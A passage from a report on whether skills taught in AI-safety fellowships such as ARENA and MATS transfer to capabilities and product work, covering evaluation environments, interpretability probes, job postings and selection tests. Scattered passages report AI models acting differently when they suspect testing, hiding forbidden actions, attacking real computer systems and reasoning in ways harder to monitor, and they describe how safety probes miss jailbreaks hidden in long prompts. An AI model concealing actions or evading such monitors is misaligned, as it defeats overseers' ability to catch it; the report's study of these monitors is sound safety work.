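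Demand has also spread beyond code. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the startup Deeptune had raised $43 million to build "training gyms" that simulate the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and software operations engineers. These simulated tasks resemble those in a product team's release test, so a person who can turn office work into tasks with a reliable score can use that skill at a company like Deeptune or on a product team.

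On the skills buyers want, one founder told Barber and Denain that subject knowledge and expert prompting mattered more than machine-learning skills when writing tasks. A researcher at one of the newer labs thought the best people were probably those who create benchmarks that others use. A bootcamp graduate has practised writing tasks and building agents, but will rarely have made a benchmark that others use.

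### Mechanize

Mechanize is the clearest case of people moving from measuring AI to building the environments that train it. Three former researchers at Epoch AI, which measures how capable models are, launched the startup in April 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*. They were Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. In their launch announcement, they said they wanted to enable the "full automation of the economy" (quoted in eWeek's *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*).

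Mechanize says on its website that it sells environments to the leading AI labs and does not train models itself. In one of these environments, a model might have to add a feature to a program or find a bug. In its job advert *Software Engineering Intern*, the company says that labs use the environments to evaluate coding models as well as train them. An intern comes up with a task, builds an automatic grader for it and runs frontier models on it. The same description would fit building a safety evaluation.

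The company has also published its own benchmark. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes GBA Eval, which Mechanize released in May 2026. The benchmark gives a coding agent 24 hours to write, from scratch, an emulator that lets a computer run games for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld console.

The founders have also tried to work out what a good task is worth. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, August 2025) assumed that a model would soon produce 500,000 tokens per attempt and make 64 attempts at each task, using computing time worth $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if a lab uses the task in five training runs. They argued that a lab spending that much on computing would be foolish to save money on a $100 task that taught the model little, and predicted that labs would pay a few thousand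 dollars per task within about a year.

They were selling expensive tasks, so they had an interest in this conclusion. The $15 figure was what customers paid to use one company's model, so it overstates the lab's cost if the lab could not have sold that computing time. Most of the prices Barber and Denain heard were lower than predicted. But it still seems right that a flaw in the grader wastes far more money in a task that a lab runs hundreds of times than in a test that someone runs once.

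Google evidently valued Mechanize's team. In August 2026, Dina described talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize had about 35 people and had said earlier that year that investors valued it at $500 million. Under the deal, Google would hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop its models, and would license the technology non-exclusively. In September, the Chinese portal 新浪网 relayed a Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal, in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed a move to Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers had reportedly moved there too.

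The case is weaker evidence of skill transfer than the price suggests. The founders came from Epoch, a research institute whose staff had not learned their skills at ARENA. They also chose openly to work on automation and were not recruited away from safety jobs. Mechanize mostly advertises for software engineers, which suggests that much of what it sells depends on general engineering ability. Still, three people with experience of measuring AI built a business on writing and grading tasks, and a frontier lab then hired at least one of them for much the same work. It is unknown how many other evaluators have made this move.

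### What does not carry over

A safety evaluator has to know why a score would matter. For the hacking test, a threat model would set out who might carry out an attack, what they can't do without help, which step the AI model would make easier and how much damage could follow. If beginners can already learn about most break-ins easily, and fail because they get caught, then capture-the-flag exercises are the wrong test, however carefully built. A supplier of training environments can skip this analysis and ask which tasks a lab will pay for.

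Expert knowledge of dangerous subjects is also less useful elsewhere. Someone testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon needs to know which laboratory steps beginners fail at and which mistakes in the model's answer would ruin the attempt. That knowledge won't improve a billing assistant, but the biologist who has it could easily find other work. Barber and Denain mention a partnership on biology workflows between Anthropic and Benchling, whose software biologists use, and think such partners probably help build environments or tasks. The biologist's broader expertise would be valuable in that work, though they would have little use for the threat-specific knowledge.

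Some tests check whether a model detects that it is being tested. An evaluator can give a model the same opportunity to misbehave twice, once in an obviously artificial story and once in what looks like ordinary work, and compare what it does. If the model behaves well only in the artificial story, its good score there is weak evidence of how it will behave after release. Such tests are vital for evaluating deception but matter less for evaluating whether a model can fix a bug. Some of the skill may still carry over to product work, since A.Team lists awareness of being tested among the problems that a commercial evaluation team has to deal with.

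Independence belongs to an evaluator's position, so they can't take it with them to a new job. An outside evaluator can publish a bad result about a company's model without the company's permission. If the same person joins the company, they keep their technical skill, but the employer decides what to publish. Even before the Google deal, Mechanize was releasing a benchmark for coding agents while selling training environments to the labs that make those agents. A government deciding whether a model is safe would want figures from someone with less at stake, though this doesn't mean Mechanize's results were wrong.

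### Would companies measure their models anyway?

Defenders of evaluation training can reply that product teams need measurement whether or not safety programmes teach it. A company cannot keep improving a support assistant unless it can tell whether a change helped. If ARENA participants' estimates are right, people can also learn the basic skills quickly on their own. On this view, a course that teaches 26 people adds almost nothing to what companies can already do.

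The reply is convincing for bootcamp skills but weaker for people who have spent years building good benchmarks. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Mechanize was offering salaries of up to $500,000, which suggests that few people can do the job well. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the main limit on growth was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and that people who could manage that work were hard to find. An experienced evaluator who moves from safety to capabilities work could therefore make a real difference to a lab.

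Evaluations also inform governments as well as companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built Inspect to test frontier models. Without people who can do this work, a regulator would have to rely on the developers' own figures. A product team's private release test doesn't give the public independent evidence, so it can't replace the work of outside evaluators even if the code is nearly identical.

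Publishing an evaluation can help both safety and capabilities work. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect has offered bounties for training environments, including some based on well-known benchmarks, so a test can become training material without its author changing jobs. Evaluators can make this less likely by publishing the method and scores but keeping the tasks private, although outsiders then can't check whether the tasks were any good.

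## Interpretability tools

Interpretability tools need access to the numbers a model computes between its input and output. Many companies that build products on AI models never see those numbers. An evaluator needs less access and can do good work with only the model's inputs and outputs.

### What a fellow learns to do

As a transformer processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and revises the list at every layer. A medium-sized open model might have 4,096 activations per token at each layer. To read them, a researcher attaches a hook, a small function that saves a copy of the activations when the model reaches a chosen layer. The researcher can then run the model once over thousands of texts and do many experiments on the cached activations.

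ARENA teaches these methods with TransformerLens, a software library for studying a model's internals. Participants in its eighth course rated their competence in interpretability at 3.7 out of ten beforehand and 6.3 afterwards, a smaller gain than in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

The simplest tool is the linear probe, which turns activations into a probability:

probability = σ( w·h + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

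The probe computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To build a probe for hacking requests, a fellow would collect a few thousand requests, label each one harmful or harmless, cache the activations, and fit w and b by logistic regression. A result of 2 means an estimated 88% chance that the request is harmful, and a result of −2 means a 12% chance.

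A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + α·v

To get the steering vector v, a researcher might average the activations over flattering answers and subtract the average over plain ones. If the model flatters more when α is positive and less when it is negative, v affects the behaviour. If α is too large, the text turns to nonsense. In one of the course's exercises, participants work out why a steering experiment failed.

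For probes and steering vectors, the researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that finds candidate concepts without labels:

f = ReLU( W₁h + b₁ ) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂, trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σf

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is much longer than h, often with tens of thousands of entries. The first term of the objective rewards an accurate reconstruction of h, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry, or feature, stands for one concept, and they guess what that concept is by reading the texts that activate the feature most.

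An attribution graph shows how such features combine on a single prompt. The fellow estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removes the weak links, and tests the rest by switching features off. An expert still has to interpret the result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves".

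### Cheap classifiers on live traffic

Companies have made most use of probes, the simplest of these tools, because they take so little compute to run. A probe on 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations per token. A separate monitor model with one billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or two billion per token, about 250,000 times as many. The probe needs so few only because the main model has already computed the activations to answer the user.

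The compute saving for a whole system is much smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to refuse. The researchers tested it on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that conversations are scored but the scores are not acted on. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design that ran a classifier on everything.

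The probe accounts for only part of that reduction. Escalating only 5.5% of conversations cuts the second stage's compute by a factor of about 18, if those conversations are about as long as the others. A more efficient classifier accounts for much of the rest. All the researchers work at Anthropic, which benefits if customers and regulators believe that its safeguards are cheap and rarely interfere with normal use.

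Google DeepMind has a similar system. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now running in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a language model did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also found that the basic method, a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, which matters to anyone who has learned only that method.

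For example, suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, of which 100 form a hacking request and score +5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.99, so the probe lets the prompt through. If an engineer instead averages each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average, the score is +5. A more elaborate version of this method missed only 3% of the long attacks.

Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about eight gigabytes, so the team had to build special software to move the data. They also had to decide how to weigh different errors, and when setting the threshold they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Much of this is ordinary product engineering, and a bootcamp exercise on a small, clean dataset gives little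 practice in it.

Google has an interest in its safeguards looking good, but the researchers published many unfavorable results. Every method they tested missed at least some known jailbreaks, and they say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

### Goodfire and the value of sparse autoencoders

The best-documented use outside the frontier labs comes from Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. Its customer Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter personal data out of text before passing it to other systems. Rakuten could not let Goodfire train on real customer data, so Goodfire had to train the probes on synthetic examples and make them work on real messages in English and Japanese.

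*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Goodfire, 2025) reports that probes on sparse autoencoder features made this transition better than the alternatives, and that Rakuten deployed them. The probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common set-ups that use a language model as judge, with comparable accuracy. Goodfire's sales page for the same project gives the lower end as 15. The probes read the activations of a "sidecar", a separate model whose internals can be inspected. They scored 96%, against 51% when the sidecar itself judged the text by answering a question about it. The gap between these scores is less impressive than it looks, because a company that wanted a language model as judge would probably choose a stronger one.

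Goodfire was selling the method it tested. Other evidence on sparse autoencoders is mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes, and gave research on them a lower priority. But *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes on autoencoder features beat probes on raw activations. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a 2026 interview, Goodfire's staff discussed cases where classifiers on raw activations do better than the features. An engineer with a new detection problem should probably start with a plain probe, then test whether an autoencoder does better.

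### Debugging and steering

There is a better case for using sparse autoencoders to find faults in data. Smith and colleagues found them fairly helpful for spotting accidental patterns in poor datasets. For example, if all the harmful examples in a training set end with a question mark and the harmless ones don't, a probe may learn to detect question marks instead of harm. A product team that trains a classifier on customer messages faces the same problem.

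Anthropic has used newer tools to investigate its own models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies are trained with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction more accurate. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

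Other companies seem to want this kind of diagnosis too. OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's interest in a purchase of more than $5 billion suggests demand, but it doesn't show that the tools would have explained the breaches. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, so it also stands to gain if buyers value the technology highly.

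Steering has much less evidence of commercial use. *Goodfire Ember* (Balsam, Deng and colleagues, 2024) announced an interface to Goodfire's tools, and Goodfire later described steering through sparse autoencoders as a promising application. Its staff have also demonstrated live steering of Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. A demonstration doesn't show that steering works better than improving the prompt or fine-tuning the model, which most product teams would try first.

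A project from the Anthropic Fellows Program has made steering easier to set up. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons from open models, used without extra training or labelled examples, steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

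### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original aim of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into parts and showing how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had found a full explanation hard to reach, and it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

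Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Tools that translate internal activity into text have progressed faster than attempts to explain that activity fully, and they now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey does not think these monitors are reliable enough to be the main defence.

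Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, co-wrote it and also worked on the negative results for sparse autoencoders. His 2026 additions to the course include linear probes and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Participants therefore learn tools close to those Anthropic uses, alongside older methods that both labs now rely on less.

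This change brings interpretability closer to product work inside a frontier lab. A production monitor has to run fast, handle unfamiliar traffic and raise few false alarms, whereas a research diagram only has to be accurate. The monitors still serve a safety purpose, but maintaining them would give people experience that a product team could use.

### What a product engineer could use

Outside the labs, how far interpretability skills carry over depends a lot on how a company gets its model. Many product engineers send text to a supplier's interface and get text back. The supplier keeps the activations, so a fellow who moved to such a company could not attach a hook to the model. The costs in this table use the earlier example and assume a sidecar with one billion parameters.

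| How the company runs its model | Probes | Added cost per token | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a text-only interface | None | – | None |
| Text-only interface plus an open sidecar | On the sidecar's activations | About 2 billion operations | Only of the sidecar |
| An open model on its own machines | On the main model's activations | About 8,000 operations | Possible |

A sidecar provides activations to read, but it has to process all the text itself. It therefore costs about as much to run as the separate one-billion-parameter monitor, and the 250,000-fold saving disappears. It can still be much cheaper than using a large language model as a judge, as in Rakuten's case. But its activations can't be used to explain why the main model behaved as it did, so it is more useful for filtering text than for debugging.

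Even with full access, a company may need few people who know the methods well. Fitting a linear probe is logistic regression, which many data scientists already know. Companies can also buy the tools from Goodfire, which announced its own interpretability fellowship in October 2025. A team at Google searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests variations of a program. One design it found performed about as well as the team's best.

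The tools also go out of date quickly. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents an improved way of reading concepts from activations, which came out of an Anthropic Fellows project and can directly replace the version Anthropic had recently introduced. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) questions the need for sparse autoencoders. Researchers adopted them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now thinks the field misread that evidence and can study most neurons directly. If this working hypothesis is right, part of what fellows have learned will be mostly of historical interest.

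The habits behind the tools should last longer. Suppose a billing assistant wrongly refuses refunds in 20 of 50 test runs, and its engineer can see only the assistant's text. The engineer removes one paragraph of the instructions, and the failures fall to 3 in 50. Adding the same paragraph to a version that worked brings the failures back. An interpretability researcher does much the same when switching a feature off to see whether a behaviour stops, then steering with it to bring the behaviour back. Good software engineers often debug this way without interpretability training, so a fellowship may deserve only part of the credit. But fellows get a lot of practice at it on language models, where the same input can give different results and a plausible first explanation is often wrong.

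## What employers ask for and test

Anthropic's fellowship began as a route into safety research, but it now also recruits people to make the company's models more capable. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered only safety topics and looked for people motivated by "reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". By June it had opened tracks in machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, and wanted fellows motivated by "making sure AI is safe and beneficial for society as a whole". It also no longer required an interest in moving into AI safety research, and accepted an interest in "empirical AI research" instead.

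### The fellowship tracks

The minimum requirements for every track are fluent Python and four months of full-time availability. USC Viterbi told its students in September 2026 that applicants don't need a doctorate, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers. The tracks differ in the experience that makes a candidate stand out. In this table, the safety criteria come from the January posting and the security criteria from a copy on the job board hotfix.jobs.

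| Track | Typical projects | Experience that helps |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Overseeing models that outperform people; building model organisms; interpretability | Machine-learning research, language models, deep-learning software, open-source projects |
| AI security | Testing whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks; defending models against jailbreaks | Authorised break-ins to test security, finding software vulnerabilities, machine-learning research |
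| Machine-learning systems and performance | Simulating AI chips' workloads on ordinary processors; making open-source software run on more kinds of chip | Complex machine-learning systems, distributed computing, debugging training runs |
| Reinforcement learning | Building training environments, some for capabilities and some for safety; improving algorithms and training data | The same as for machine-learning systems |

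A fifth track covers economics and policy.

Anthropic uses almost identical wording for the systems and reinforcement learning criteria, except that it gives trading as an example of where a systems fellow might have worked with large distributed systems. Someone could therefore be a strong candidate without having worked on AI safety, or even at an AI company.

The tracks also share some history. In one project, fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anthropic listed it as a past safety project in January and later cited it as an example of engineering-heavy work when advertising the systems track. One of the project's two mentors, Alwin Peng, is now a potential mentor on that track.

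Anthropic distinguishes the tracks by purpose. Its June posting separated safety and security fellows from those on "capabilities-focused projects". Constellation, Anthropic's recruiting partner for the programme, supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the others directly. At the time, everyone applied through the same portal, and Anthropic said it was working to separate the applications. By October it had combined the systems and reinforcement learning tracks in one posting with its own application form (WFH.team, *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*).

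Joseph Miller raised the problem of people joining a safety programme and getting a capabilities project. Separate forms should help with this, but the reinforcement learning track still includes both kinds of work. Of two fellows who met the same criteria, one might build environments that make Claude better at chemistry and the other might build environments for safety tasks.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that "all safety work is capabilities work." He gave the example of RLHF, which researchers meant to make models easier to steer. That also made the models more useful, which gave companies a reason to build them faster. Kidd's argument is about research findings, so it doesn't imply that any safety researcher could do any capabilities job. Anthropic's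 preference for people who know distributed systems suggests that many could not.

### Job requirements and ARENA's timetable

A rough way to compare a course with a job is to list the skills and experience the employer wants and look for each in the course timetable. In the count below, a requirement scores 1 if ARENA gives direct practice in it, ½ if the course covers a small or indirect version, and 0 otherwise. The count excludes personal traits, such as caring about the effects of AI. The overlap is the total score divided by the number of requirements.

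Three of the four roles come from Anthropic's postings:

- Anthropic's Alignment Science team wants researchers and engineers to run safety experiments. The requirements were the same in January and July 2026.
- For another role, Anthropic wants someone to fine-tune models to be more honest and harmless and to help put the improvements into production. The job combines safety with model training.
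- The reinforcement learning fellowship represents capabilities work.

Employers described the product engineering requirements to MATS in late 2025. These requirements apply to the people at frontier labs who put safety research into production.

| Role | Taught (1) | Partly taught (½) | Not taught (0) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Familiarity with technical safety research | Engineering experience; experience of AI research projects | – | 2 / 3 = 67% |
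| Fine-tuning for honesty and harmlessness | Training models; metrics and evaluation frameworks | Python; implementing published research; interpreting results | Master's degree, doctorate or equivalent experience | 3.5 / 6 = 58% |
| Reinforcement learning fellowship | Training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models | Debugging training | Building complex systems; keeping them reliable; distributed computing | 1.5 / 5 = 30% |
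| Production engineering | – | Improving one behaviour without harming others | Senior-level software engineering; knowing the company's systems; working in a large codebase | 0.5 / 4 = 13% |

ARENA comes closest to the safety research role. That job includes writing scripts and prompts that produce evaluation questions, and in the evaluations week ARENA participants build a pipeline that generates questions with a language model.

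The fine-tuning role is nearly as close, and none of its six requirements in the table mentions safety. An engineer who had spent three years improving a customer support model could meet all of them. Someone who did well in the fine-tuning role should also have most of what a product team needs for fine-tuning.

ARENA spends a whole week on reinforcement learning, but its overlap with the reinforcement learning fellowship is only 30%. Another posting, in which Anthropic advertised for an engineer to build tools for developing rewards, helps explain why. The work includes detecting reward hacking, comparing rewards from preference models with rewards from programs, and monitoring reward quality during training runs. ARENA participants meet most of these ideas in a few days of exercises, but the engineer has to turn them into a platform that other researchers can depend on, which takes much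 more software engineering.

These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. If partial matches counted for nothing, the four figures would be 33%, 33%, 20% and 0%. They would be 100%, 83%, 40% and 25% if partial matches counted in full. Production engineering comes last either way, but the gap between safety research and reinforcement learning is less certain. Anthropic lists three personal traits for the safety role and one for the fellowship. Counting those traits as requirements that ARENA doesn't teach would lower the overlaps to 2 / 6 = 33% and 1.5 / 6 = 25%, and remove most of the gap.

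The count also gives every requirement equal weight, though an employer might reject anyone without strong software engineering and overlook the rest. It doesn't measure depth either. "Experience with ML model training" could mean a week of exercises to an applicant and two years of work to the person hiring. An advert also describes an ideal candidate, which is why Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. The skills of the people it hires might match ARENA's timetable better or worse than its adverts do.

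Participants also bring skills that ARENA didn't teach. A physicist with a doctorate would already meet the degree requirement for the fine-tuning role and have years of practice at interpreting experiments. Five weeks at ARENA could then fill the remaining gaps, even though the course alone covers little more than half of the list.

### Coding tests and work tests

Fellowships choose people partly with the same tests technology companies use. MATS reviews applicants' CVs and gives some of them a CodeSignal programming test, and Kidd compared both with standard practice at other tech companies. ARENA gives applicants a coding test and an interview. Anthropic's fellowship uses technical assessments and interviews, and its June process also included a research discussion.

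People who get into a fellowship have already shown some of the ability that a product company would test for. A MATS alumnus who passes a coding interview at a software company might well have been able to pass it before MATS.

Some MATS mentors prefer to set their own tests, and Kidd likes these best because they can be very close to the research itself. Applicants to work with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda spend about ten hours on a small project, with AI help if they want it, and present what they find. The test shows whether someone can choose a question worth asking, which a coding exercise with a fixed specification can't show. It is harder to run and mark, so MATS still uses general tests for many applicants.

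AI tools are changing the general tests as well. In January 2026 MATS still checked its coding tests for AI use, but it was considering tests that would allow it. Kidd said some companies already let candidates use AI assistants in coding interviews, since employees use them all the time. Such an interview would give more credit for noticing bad code and less for writing a standard algorithm from memory.

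There is little evidence on whether coding tests identify good safety researchers. The most detailed figures are in a working analysis by MATS (2026), dated May 10, 2026, written to help plan selection for the autumn cohort. It has no named author and its samples are fairly small, so its findings are only suggestive.

The analysis uses the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well CodeSignal scores predicted admission. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who got in scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose three successful applicants scored 80, 70 and 50, and four unsuccessful ones scored 75, 60, 40 and 30. The successful applicant scored higher in 9 of the 12 possible pairs (four for the 80, three for the 70 and two for the 50), so the AUC is 9 / 12 = 0.75.

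MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives these results for three cohorts that took the same test:

| MATS cohort | Applicants | Passed selection | AUC | Fellows with mentor ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8th | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9th | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The last column shows how closely the ranking of fellows by test score matches their ranking by mentor rating. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they had no consistent relationship. Applicants with higher test scores were more likely to get in, but among those who became fellows, higher scorers did not get better ratings from their mentors.

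These results don't show that coding ability is useless for research. With about 60 or 70 fellows per cohort, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.25, so a modest link could easily go unnoticed. The AUC is also partly circular, because reviewers could probably see the scores when they chose whom to admit.

Another problem is that mentors rated only the people who got in. Someone admitted with a weak coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent research record, and may have done well because of it. This could hide a real benefit of coding skill among admitted fellows. Similarly, height matters a great deal in professional basketball, but it would look much less important if you compared only professional players.

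For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS tried a different balance, scoring applicants to the empirical track on research skills (50%), technical skills (35%) and soft skills (15%). Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical score, or 17.5% of the total, and software engineering made up 10.5% of the total. But according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, this score had almost no correlation with results on a take-home test designed by Anthropic (0.05, among 87 people), and CodeSignal's correlation was only slightly higher (0.15). These 87 people had also passed earlier selection, so the same problem applies.

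MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that past publications were the most consistent signal in its analysis. They helped to predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published after the programme. Kidd also said in the interview that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average. It seems plausible that past research is the best evidence of research ability, and that coding tests mainly exclude people who can't program well enough.

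### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS has also asked employers what they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, it held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in AI safety. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, yams, Jones and colleagues divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an existing research agenda. Connectors link theory to experiments and create new agendas. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects.

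Safety teams at frontier labs mostly wanted iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators most, while those with 10 to 30 staff had a greater need for amplifiers. Few employers wanted connectors, since a small organisation had usually formed around one connector's ideas and needed people to carry them out. When MATS asked one interviewee about hiring another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said that many of those around "don't actually have very good ideas".

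Nearly all iterators had first proved themselves outside AI safety, often as engineers in industry or academia. Skills therefore move both into and out of safety work, and the field has depended on people bringing them in. But according to yams and colleagues, an iterator hired from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training. So some of what a safety researcher knows must be specific to safety, and would presumably be less useful if the researcher left the field.

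They also suggested that if two people had the same CodeSignal score, the one who finished faster was the stronger iterator. The later analysis of MATS cohorts used scores rather than speed, but it gives little reason to expect such a test to distinguish between people already good enough to get into MATS.

MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 and found that demand was still strongest for iterators. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the day-to-day experimental work. MATS later told a reader that labs wanted a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with extremely good research taste. Interviewees called taste perhaps the most essential skill and one of the hardest to develop.

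Kidd, by contrast, predicted in January 2026 that amplifiers would be the most sought-after within a year or two. Kidd also said that hardly anyone hires connectors, because the good ones are already well known and often lead their own organisations. Both predictions could be right. A new research agenda may be extremely valuable to the field without creating a job for the person who thought of it, who might have to find a grant and start an organisation instead.

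MATS presents the 2025 findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study, and it has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. The interviewees worked in or funded AI safety, so their answers are a poor guide to what a pretraining team or a software company wants. Still, research taste is a fairly general skill, and a capabilities team with limited computing time needs it too. Fellowships that succeed in teaching it could therefore make their fellows more useful to capabilities teams.

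According to the 2025 interviews, when employers decide whether to trust a candidate, they rely most on having worked with them or on a recommendation from a colleague they know. Senior researchers have little time to supervise people, so a bad hire takes up time they can't spare. Academic references are much less useful to them, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". MATS benefits from this conclusion, since its fellowship supplies such recommendations, but the reasoning is convincing for any small field.

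A researcher's recommendation may carry over to another job less well than the skills it describes. An Anthropic researcher's praise would mean a lot to a capabilities team at Anthropic, whose members can ask the researcher about the fellow. A company that makes accounting software may never have heard of the researcher. It would then have to rely on a CV and a coding test, and the fellow would compete with other capable programmers.

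### Research code and production code

According to MATS's 2025 interviewees, frontier labs have separate jobs for doing safety research and for putting it into production. A researcher can show in a paper that a method reduces harmful answers, but a production engineer then has to make it work without making the model worse at anything else.

Suppose a new fine-tuning method cuts the share of harmful answers from 2% to 1%. That would be a good result in a paper, but the production team might find that the model now solves 66% of its programming tests instead of 70% and refuses more harmless requests. The team would have to change the training data, retrain the model and repeat the tests, perhaps several times, while other teams were also changing the model. MATS concludes that nobody can study this work properly outside a frontier lab, because only the labs have all these competing demands.

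Labs mostly fill production jobs from their existing engineering staff, who already know the systems and standards. That makes it hard for fellows to move straight into production work, even on safety. Fellows with expertise in a particular area, such as evaluations, have a better chance of getting a research role.

The interviewees wanted people who could navigate a large codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams and write code suited to how long it will be used. Fellows get less practice at this. A fellow might write 500 lines to produce the results for a paper and never run them again, so writing them quickly makes sense. A production engineer might change 30 lines that dozens of colleagues depend on, and most of the work is reading the surrounding code, testing the change, getting it reviewed and making sure it can be undone.

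The gap already existed in 2024, when yams and colleagues reported that virtually all roles at the frontier labs, including research roles, required very strong software development skills. They warned that many developers would risk "drowning" in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Even Anthropic's fellows get little practice on the company's systems. ARENA's recent intake may start further behind, because only four people in its eighth course had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers.

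AI coding tools don't seem to have closed the gap either. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get far more out of them, because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept it and build something that a colleague later has to rewrite.

All this concerns production work at the largest AI companies, where codebases are unusually large and mistakes have unusually serious consequences. The gap should matter less at a small company that fine-tunes open models, because a new employee has much less existing code to learn.

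To help fellows get jobs at the labs, MATS's interviewees suggested giving them a shared computing cluster and a large model codebase to work on together. Fellows would review each other's changes and learn to build on other people's code. This would make them better candidates for safety jobs at a frontier lab, but it would also teach them much of what they currently lack to get capabilities and product roles.

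## Where alumni work

Published figures for the share of fellowship alumni who work on making models more capable range from 1.4% to about 10%. Most of these figures are about MATS alumni, and most come from MATS itself. The best-documented figure is the 1.4%, which depends on one person's answer.

### The 2024 MATS survey

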